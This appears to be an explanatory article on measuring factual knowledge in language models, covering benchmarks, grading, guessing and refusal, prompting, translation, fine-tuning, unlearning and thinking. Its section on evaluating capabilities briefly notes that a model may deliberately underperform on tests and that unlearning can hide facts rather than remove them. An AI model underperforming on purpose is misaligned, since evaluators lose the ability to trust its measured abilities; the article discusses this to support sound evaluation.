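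Once a test is published, its questions and answers can end up in training text, and a model may then learn the answers from the test rather than from ordinary sources. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason, but it also publishes a smaller set. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public set as on the private one.

### Specific facts, general knowledge and reasoning

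All these tests concern specific facts, such as who won an award or when a town was founded. A model can be good at these and poor at general knowledge of how objects and people behave, or the reverse. *Elements of World Knowledge*, or EWoK (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), tests this general knowledge, from spatial relations to social interactions. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is now on his right. The tester compares the probability the model gives the same ending after a context that fits it and after one that doesn't.

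The scene with Ali and the piano isn't in any reference book, and its names and objects are interchangeable. Someone who understands turning can handle any number of such scenes, so it makes little sense to count each one as a separate fact. EWoK and SimpleQA scores are fractions of different things, so averaging them would not measure total knowledge.

MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, mixes knowledge with reasoning. Some subjects, such as prehistory, depend mostly on recalling facts, while others, such as formal logic and elementary mathematics, depend mostly on reasoning. A medical question may require both, since a model can have stored what each drug does and still choose the wrong one for the patient. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant facts, and a right answer may come mostly from reasoning.

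A score that combines reasoning and knowledge questions can understate how much models differ in knowledge. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult academic questions, is half reasoning questions and half knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Their combined scores were 68% and 64%, so the 8-point gap in knowledge became a 4-point gap overall.

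Even SimpleQA Verified doesn't test memory alone. Haas and colleagues classified 3.7% of its questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring several steps. One of the multi-step questions is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model could recall both birth dates correctly and still get the subtraction wrong.

### Deciding whether an answer is correct

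The simplest grader checks whether the answer exactly matches the key, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it rejects correct answers written in a different form. An alias list reduces this problem by including several names for the same thing. TriviaQA, for example, takes alternative names from Wikipedia. Correct answers that aren't on the list are still rejected, including full sentences that contain a listed name.

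A tester can instead accept any reply that contains the right name. This gives credit for correct answers written as full sentences, but it also rewards a model for listing several candidates. A third method is to have another language model grade the reply, given the question and the correct answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate SimpleQA's model grader with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the correct answer is Wout Weghorst.

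| Reply | Exact match | Name appears in reply | SimpleQA's model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Wrong | Correct | Incorrect |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Wrong | Wrong | Not attempted |

The model grader is the only one of the three that separates a refusal from a wrong answer. It also seems fairly reliable on short answers, since Wei and colleagues disagreed with two of the 300 grades they checked.

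Grading still needs detailed rules, and different rules produce different scores. To find where the rules were unclear, Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark the same replies ten times with a lot of randomness, then looked at the replies whose grades varied most. These included replies that gave approximate numbers, corrected the question or suggested several answers. Under their revised rules, a reply that suggests several answers counts as not attempted unless it settles on one.

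The revised keys include an acceptable range for each numerical answer. For example, a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 has the key 8,282. The old grader rejected the answer 8,333, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Rewriting the numerical keys raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. Whether 8,333 shows knowledge is partly a matter of judgement, since it is close enough that a blind guess is unlikely, but the model didn't recall the exact figure.

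AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the question asks for a value to one decimal place and the key is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues' printed instructions for the grader aren't entirely consistent. One example marks "100.2 million" as correct when the key is 100 million, while another marks "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the key is 28. The researchers compared several grading models with human graders and chose the one that agreed best, but readers comparing scores should check that the grader and its instructions were the same.

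### Guesses and refusals

Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 out of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 60 and gets 6 right. The other declines to answer any of the 60.

| | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong | 54 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 40% |
| Correct among attempted | 46% | 100% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 46% | 57% |
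| Correct minus wrong | −8 | +40 |

The model that guesses does better on plain accuracy than the model that declines to answer, but worse on the other three measures. Both models know the same amount, so none of these differences reflects a difference in knowledge.

SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct. With c correct answers, i wrong ones and n refusals, it is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

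F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

A model can expect to raise its F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. This is because an extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether or not it succeeds, and 2 to the numerator if it does. A model with an F-score of 40%, for example, gains by guessing when it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always helps when the chance is better than even, but the threshold is lower than that for any F-score below 100%.

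The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −w, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above w / (1 + w). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues use as an example, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

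AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where p is the number of partly correct answers and a the number of refusals. The index runs from −100 to 100. Before each question, the tester tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which is only fair given the penalty. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gave a wrong one:

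hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is often described as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. This is a reasonable shorthand, although the formula leaves out lucky guesses and includes recall failures. The rate is also different from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model with 90% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% answers only 5% of the questions wrongly.

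Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses every question scores zero on the index. In November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models. Halving the penalty for wrong answers would help, since a model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of zero. Changing the penalty cannot make the index a measure of knowledge alone, however, because the score would still depend on the model's willingness to answer. That willingness matters a great deal to a user who might act on a false answer, but it makes it harder to estimate how many facts a model holds.

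Claude Opus 4's result on SimpleQA Verified shows how much refusals can lower accuracy. The model attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, about the same rate as GPT-5, which attempted 94.6%. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy across all the questions was only 19.2%, against GPT-5's 50.9%. If it had correctly answered every question it declined, its accuracy would have been 83.7%. That is very unlikely, since models tend to decline the questions they find hardest, but we can't tell from this result alone where in that range its knowledge lies.

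A tester can narrow the range by asking for an answer to every question, along with a confidence score. The tester can count every correct answer and decide afterwards which answers to treat as refusals. Wei and colleagues asked for confidence scores to test whether the scores reflect a model's reliability. Answers with higher scores were more often correct, but the scores were consistently too high.

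The tester then has to correct for lucky guesses. If a model's accuracy is A, and it guesses correctly at a rate g when it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows is (A − g) / (1 − g). In the example above, g is 6 out of 60, or 10%, so the model knows (0.46 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 40% of the answers. On a real set of open questions, nobody knows g exactly.

### How often current models guess

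The best models now score far higher on AA-Omniscience than the first models tested. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to an index of about −10. Before Artificial Analysis added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

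Claude Fable 5.1 nevertheless had the highest accuracy, 68%. The formulas imply that it answered roughly 22% of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published hallucination rate was 11%, implying an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions. These models differ much like the two in the example. Claude Fable 5.1 may store more facts, but Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered over a third of the questions, and it might have got some of those right if it had answered fully.

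The lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's newer models guess much more often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest thinking setting. GPT-6.2 Astra was also second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can store many facts and still guess often.

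Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into a general ranking, which no longer uses the index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. Scoring the two separately makes the result easier to interpret, although a model that refused every question would still get a third of the points available for these two measures.

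### Sampling error

A different selection of questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. For accuracy p on n independently drawn questions, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

and a 95% margin is about twice that. If the two models in the example kept the same rates on 1,000 questions, their accuracies would be 46% ± 3.1 and 40% ± 3.0 points. With only 100 questions, the margin for the first would be nearly 10 points. Correct minus wrong is less precise for a model that guesses, because each question moves the total up or down by a full point. On 1,000 questions, the guessing model would score −8 ± 6.2, while the margin for the other would stay at 3.0.

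The difference between two models can be measured more precisely when both answer the same questions. With separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 6-point difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of 4.3 points. If both models answer the same set and know the same 400 answers, they differ only on the 60 lucky guesses, and the margin falls to 1.5 points. Testers should therefore compare models question by question where they can.

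Related questions increase sampling error. SimpleQA has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. A model that has learned a table of these municipalities may get most of the questions right, and one that hasn't may get nearly all of them wrong. The 119 questions therefore reduce sampling error only as much as a far smaller number of independent questions would.

Repeating a test on the same questions measures how much the model's answers vary between runs. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on some models and found that the index barely changed, so they use a single run. A stable score can still differ by several points from the score on another set of questions, and a wrong answer key or a biased selection of questions will distort every run in the same way.

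## How answer format, examples, language and further training change the score

A tester who suspects that a score is too low can give the model a list of possible answers, show it solved examples, ask in another language or train it further, and then report the best score. That score is a lower bound on what the model knows only if none of the methods supplies or teaches the answers. It also needs a correction for lucky guesses, because each extra method is another chance for guessing to raise the best score.

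### Probabilities, written answers and lists of options

The smallest change is to read the model's probabilities instead of asking it to write an answer. Reading probabilities usually worked at least as well in Hu and Levy's tests on language, but results from the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain text continuation. Worked examples might have narrowed the gap, but the models, all from 2022 or earlier, were given none. The method is hard to apply to the leading models, whose developers do not release the probabilities. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, give this as one reason for sampling many written answers instead.

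Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, directly compared two answer formats on four open-weight models, using facts from 12 relations. In one format, a fact counted as known if the right answer appeared in the text the model wrote next. In the other, the researchers ranked 100 possible answers from the same relation by the probability the model gave each.

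| Prompt | Written answer | Best of 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written sentence | 45% | 71% |
| 50 examples, no sentence (explained below) | 61% | 78% |

Blind guessing among 100 options succeeds 1% of the time. The usual correction for chance, (A − g) / (1 − g), where A is accuracy and g is the success rate of blind guessing, lowers 71% only to 70.7%, so blind guessing explains very little of the 26-point gap between the formats. Part of the gap probably comes from written answers that drift off topic or put the right answer in an unexpected form. But a list also helps a model that has stored only part of the relevant information. Suppose a model has learned that a film is French but not who directed it, and five of the 100 listed directors are French. Guessing among those five succeeds 20% of the time, while the correction assumes 1%.

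The choice of wrong options affects the score, as does their number. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) asked five-option questions in Persian. In the easy version, the wrong options were random answers to other questions about the same relation. In the hard version, they were close alternatives, such as other large Iranian cities for a question about where an Iranian was born. A small model trained on English and then Persian scored 61.6% on the easy version and 46.6% on the hard one.

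Random guessing would score 20% here, but a model that had never been trained on Persian scored 31.4% and 26.0%, so g should be higher than 20%. Using the measured values gives corrected scores of 44% and 28%. The gap between them is still large, presumably because a model that has learned to connect Persian names with Iranian cities can rule out most of the easy options without knowing the fact. No correction for chance removes that advantage, so a tester has to write wrong options that are harder to rule out.

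### Examples in the prompt

Placing solved examples before the question can raise a model's score without changing its weights. The practice became common with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues reported that GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several dozen.

Later research has separated some of the reasons examples help. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote roughly 100 wordings for each of LAMA's 41 relations and tested Llama3-8B, a base model from Meta, by prompting it to fill a blank with one word.

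| What came before the question | Correct | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction only | 34.3% | 15.7% |
| Four examples from any relation | 52.1% | 81.5% |
| Four examples of the same relation, in other wordings | 68.7% | 90.7% |
| Four examples of the same relation, in the same wording | 72.7% | 91.9% |

Examples from arbitrary relations reveal almost nothing about the answer, so the first 18 points probably come from showing the model what kind of reply to give. The sharp rise in one-word answers fits this explanation. Examples of the same relation add another 17 points. They clarify the question but also show what the answers tend to be, which makes guessing easier.

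In the worst case, an example in the prompt contains the answer. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, asked BERT-large to complete "Rodmarton is a", where Rodmarton is an English village. Its top prediction was "farmer". When they first gave it an example sentence saying that a particular airport is an airport, "village" came second, with a probability of 14.7%. When the example was "Nantmor is a village", "village" came first, with 75.5%. The airport result is reasonable evidence that BERT had stored something about Rodmarton, but the Nantmor result is much weaker evidence because BERT could simply have repeated the word.

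Giving BERT-large ten examples about similar subjects raised its score on T-REx, the largest part of LAMA, from 32.5% to 44.8%. Some of that gain is legitimate because the examples clarify the expected form of the answer. For instance, LAMA's template for religions fits an adjective such as "Islamic", but the answer key has "Islam". On Google-RE, which covers births and deaths, the same method lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted guesses BERT was making from people's names.

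Wu and colleagues used lists of examples instead of sentences, to avoid hints in the wording. To ask when Einstein was born, their method lists other people with their birth years and ends with his name, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". An earlier study had found that "is elected" worked better than "has the position of" for questions about what office a person held, but "elected" rules out answers such as professor.

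When the prompt has no sentence stating the relation, the model has to infer it from the examples, and one is often too few. Given "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama2-7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. With four examples, it gave 1939, his year of birth. Wu and colleagues chose 50 examples, which produced the higher scores in the table of formats above.

Fifty examples also show the model what typical answers look like, which could make answers easier to guess. Wu and colleagues partly tested this by listing 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and replacing 40 of them with invented people. Mistral-7B gave the invented people's birth years a probability near zero, so the list had not made birth years easy to guess. The test covers only one relation, and answers may be easier to guess when there are fewer possibilities, as with positions in a football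 team. Giving 40 real laureates false birth years did more harm than adding invented people, because it made the correct years of the laureates listed near them much less probable.

Examples may make recall more reliable without uncovering many more facts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Llama3-8B correctly answered at least one version of the question for 87.6% of the facts with no examples, and for 86.3% with four examples in the same wording. Lucky answers could inflate both figures, because each question had about 260 versions on average. If each version had an independent 1% chance of a lucky answer, 93% of the facts the model had never learned would count as known. The versions are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the model may still know fewer than 87.6% of the facts.

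### The language of the question

A model may state a fact correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A Gemini model wrote and translated the questions, and human annotators checked both steps. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The paper gives the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. German websites mention him often, but other websites rarely do.

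When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the original language, it also answered correctly in other languages 65.0% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure was 67.0%. Testing only in translation would therefore miss about a third of the facts these models could state in the original language. The script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro's rate was 100% from German to Indonesian, which both use the Latin alphabet, but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family answered more questions correctly in the original language, but above 14 billion parameters the share they also answered correctly in other languages rose only slightly.

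Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints and counted the questions it got right in both languages.

| Hint | Right in both languages |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the original language | 41.4% |
| The language and the title of the Wikipedia article | 47.4% |
| The article's text, in the original language | 94.3% |

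With the first three hints, the model must still recall the answer from its weights. A title could occasionally reveal an answer, but most of the gain from 34.5% to 47.4% probably comes from better recall. The article's text supplies the answer, so the 94.3% score does not measure parametric knowledge. It does show that the model could understand the questions and transfer an answer between languages.

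Piratla and colleagues argue that most of the remaining errors are noise. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each ECLeKTic question ten times in each language. One question was when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi. Its answers in other languages were scattered over many years but centred close to 1992. If the model could not access the fact outside Hindi, its answers would probably centre on a different year.

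To compare answers given in words, they converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the vectors. For about 90% of the questions, the average for the original language was as close to the average for the other languages as correct answers in different languages are to one another. They conclude that the models have the knowledge in every language but are less sure of it in some.

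The 90% may be too high, because each average for the other languages combined answers from all 11. A model could consistently give a wrong answer in Japanese and still have an average close to the right one. Answers that centre on 1992 could also come from a rough idea that the organisation is a few decades old. The finding is still a good reason to ask each question several times in each language before concluding that a fact has not carried over.

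Two further experiments suggest that the difficulty often lies in recognising names. When Piratla and colleagues put names in their original spelling into the translated questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost in translation. In the other experiment, adding the question in five more languages to the prompt raised the share of questions answered correctly in both languages from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The added versions came from ECLeKTic's own checked translations, which an ordinary user would not have, and Piratla and colleagues left out any in the script of the original question. Neither method reveals the answer, so both gains are evidence of knowledge that the plain question did not bring out.

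These studies have to assume that a model saw each fact mainly in one language. Oji and colleagues controlled this by changing the training text. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian web text and tested it in Persian on 500 facts. They then repeated the training with different sentences removed from the Persian text.

| Removed from the Persian text | Persian accuracy (hard options) |
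|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject | 32.4% |
| A similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |
| All of it (English model only) | 26.0% |

The full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English model. Without any sentences about the subjects, the gain was only 6.4 points, and the control with unrelated text shows that having less text overall did not cause the drop. Most of what this model could state about the subjects in Persian therefore came from Persian text. Removing only the sentences that contained both subject and answer did not fully prevent the model from learning these facts, probably because it could also connect the two across neighbouring sentences.

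This is consistent with the results of Piratla and colleagues, whose models are far larger and were probably trained on text containing many of the names in several languages. Oji and colleagues' model was never trained on the subjects' names in Persian script, so it may have stored a fact in English but failed to match the Persian name to the right person. In either case, to find out whether a model has a fact at all, a tester should ask in the language in which people write about that fact most.

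### Training the model to answer

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It can teach the model to answer in the right form, but because it changes the weights, it can also add facts or make the model worse at recalling existing ones.

Instruction tuning, which makes a model useful as an assistant, often lowers its score on these tests. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the base version of Llama2-7B scored 66% and the tuned version 59% when given four examples in the same wording. Wu and colleagues found a drop in almost every pair of models they compared. Both groups suggest that tuning may have caused the models to lose some of their knowledge, but a lower score alone can't establish that, since a tuned model may also have become worse at continuing a bare list or pattern.

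In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer questions closed-book, meaning without looking anything up. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 60.5% on TriviaQA after an extra round of pretraining in which it filled in missing names and dates.

The test questions were separate from the training questions, but some covered the same facts. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined TriviaQA and two similar sets and found that 60–70% of the test answers were also answers to training questions, and that about 30% of the test questions closely paraphrased a training question. A fine-tuned model could have learned some of its answers from the training questions, much as the tuned prompts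 for BERT picked up common answers from their training facts.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and others first used repeated questions to sort facts into those that a Google model knew to some degree and those it never got right. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two. The model learned the new facts more slowly than it picked up the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on facts outside the training set. Stopping early avoided much of the damage. A tester who wants to reveal existing knowledge should therefore train mostly on facts the model can already state, and stop before it memorises the rest. (Reinforcement learning on trivia questions, another form of further training, belongs with thinking in the next section.)

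### Testing on facts left out of the training

Research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, provides the clearest example of using fine-tuning to find hidden facts. After unlearning, a model fails questions it used to answer. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether the facts are gone or only harder to reach.

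One of their sets consists of multiple-choice questions about the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in the set, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They then divided the questions into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth.

The test is informative because it uses questions left out of the retraining. A high score on the retrained questions would not have shown that the model still stored the answers, because the retraining had just taught them. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help with the year of another, so retraining can restore a model's tendency to answer such questions but cannot supply the 157 years left out. If the model gets those right, it must still have stored them.

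Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. One trains the model to give the facts a lower probability, one disrupts its internal activity on the subject, and one trains it on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Unlearning had mostly hidden the facts, and an ordinary test would have counted them as missing.

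The 88% includes lucky guesses among four options. For example, if the original model scored 75% and the retrained one 66%, the ratio would be 88%. Correcting both scores for chance would lower it to 82%, which would still leave most of the facts in the weights.

The method works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on four-fifths of the set. Its best score on the rest, across several training settings, was 31.2%. Guessing would give 25%, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points. Since 31.2% was also the highest of several results, the retraining taught the model little or nothing about the birth years left out.

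However, when they first taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy with two of the three methods. A model that guessed would recover at least 25%, so these methods may have removed most of the facts. Roger (2024) explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that an earlier version of the experiment found the opposite because the dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. He concludes that facts added by fine-tuning are probably a poor substitute for facts from pretraining when testing unlearning.

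A low score on the group left out of retraining does not prove that the facts are gone. Retraining works by undoing something that affects all the facts, so it might fail if each fact were hidden in a different way. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case with a model that definitely contained the facts. They taught it people's birth years by adjusting only the first half of the network, then trained only the second half to hide some of those years and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find selectively hidden facts, at least in this artificial case.

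### Evaluating capabilities

The same problem arises when evaluators test a model's abilities, such as finding security flaws in software. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques applied after the main training, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so an outside tester may gain less from them today.

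Evaluators have responded by asking testers to show that they tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to testing models without the safety training that might conceal an ability, and to considering what realistic attackers could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises testers in *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) to read failed attempts and separate real limits from failures that are easy to fix, such as a refusal or a formatting mistake. A model may also underperform deliberately, but Roger expects tests based on fine-tuning and separate questions to be fairly resistant to this.

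Such tests are harder to construct for skills than for facts. Training on one programming task can improve performance on another, so a higher score on the tasks left out of training might reflect new learning rather than existing ability. For this reason, Deeb and Roger say that their method does not cover abilities such as coding. The distinction is very important for measuring what the model could already do before the test, though it may matter little to an evaluator worried about misuse, since an attacker with access to the weights could also teach the model the skill.

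## How thinking and repeated sampling change the score

Thinking before answering lets a model break a hard calculation into easier steps. It can also change the answer to a simple factual question, which has no steps to work through. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) gives the example of the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year, 2019, with thinking switched off and the right one, 2018, with thinking switched on.

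### The same weights with thinking on and off

The example comes from a larger experiment in *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models that can run with or without thinking: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference in score comes from the elicitation method, not from what the model stores.

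The researchers used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. The EntityQuestions half covers four relations: a product's maker, a musician's record label, a book's author and a person's spouse. They picked these relations because the answers are hard to guess.

For each question they sampled 100 answers and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then for one question

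pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the reported figure is the average over all questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, nearly doubling it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified at some values of k. The gap between scores with and without thinking often widened as k grew. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should shrink at large k, so Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are effectively out of reach without it.

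The sampling settings may explain part of the Qwen result. Following the developer's advice, the researchers sampled each token from the top 95% of the probability mass with thinking on, but only the top 80% with thinking off. The tighter limit cuts out unlikely answers that might otherwise appear in a hundred samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes, so its gains are better evidence of the effect of thinking.

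The researchers also report that weaker models benefit more. They average the relative gain in pass@k, weighting each gain in proportion to k, so just over half the weight falls on values of k above 70. Using relative gains favours models that start low, because a rise from 10% to 20% counts five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

Thinking helped no more on the 97 questions in SimpleQA Verified that need reasoning or several steps than on the 903 simple ones, although 97 questions are too few for a precise comparison. Thinking can help more when a question takes several steps. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) found that it added 21 points to GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA but 50 on FRAMES, which has questions such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. But breaking a question into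 steps can't explain a gain on single-step questions, such as who married whom.

### Meaningless filler

One possible explanation is that thinking gives the network more computation, regardless of what the thinking text means. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so every extra token before the answer adds computation it can use to produce that answer.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written this text itself.

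| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

(The last row leaves out 25 and 39 questions respectively, so it is not exactly comparable with the others.)

A model might also do better with thinking on simply because its training favoured that mode. To check, the researchers inserted the filler phrase only once. This did consistently worse than the long filler, so the length itself must help.

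On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler increased up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell steadily as the filler grew to 16,000. No length matched real thinking on the summary measure, although the table suggests that filler provides most of the gain when the model answers only once. Real thinking may have a bigger advantage when the model answers many times because the thinking differs each time and so leads to more varied answers.

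### Recalled facts

When a model thinks before answering a simple question, it often writes down related facts but rarely a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that writing down these facts makes the answer easier to recall. They call this factual priming.

To test this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed facts that only repeated the question, as well as any statement that revealed the correct answer or the model's chosen answer. They then gave the remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its thinking. As a control, they used meaningless sentences of about the same length.

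Both versions clearly beat their controls. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts alone worked as well as full thinking and used far less text.

Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also got the answer right with thinking off when the researchers supplied the facts about the other kings, but not when they supplied filler. (Listing nine kings also helps with counting to the tenth, so this is not a pure case of recall.)

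The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so a model may have just picked up the answer from its prompt, as in the earlier example of BERT and the village of Nantmor. The researchers then ran a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above the control, which is good evidence that related facts help recall.

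The recalled facts can be false. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, to check each extracted fact. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

A model probably invents more facts when it knows little about a subject, so these gaps don't establish that invented facts cause wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared, for each question, the success rate when the thinking contained false facts with the rate when it didn't. Lines fitted to a plot of the first rate against the second had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. But random error in the second rate also flattens a fitted line, and some of these rates come from only ten samples, so the true effect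 may be smaller.

The checker was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, which could penalise true facts about obscure subjects. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but that is a small sample for an audit of this size.

Keeping only the samples whose thinking contained facts that were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This selection relies on web search, so the higher scores don't measure parametric knowledge alone.

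### Training a model to think about facts

Developers train models to think mainly on mathematics and programming, so the models may not have learned to think well about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Model | No thinking | Default thinking | Thinking with the added cue |
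|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |

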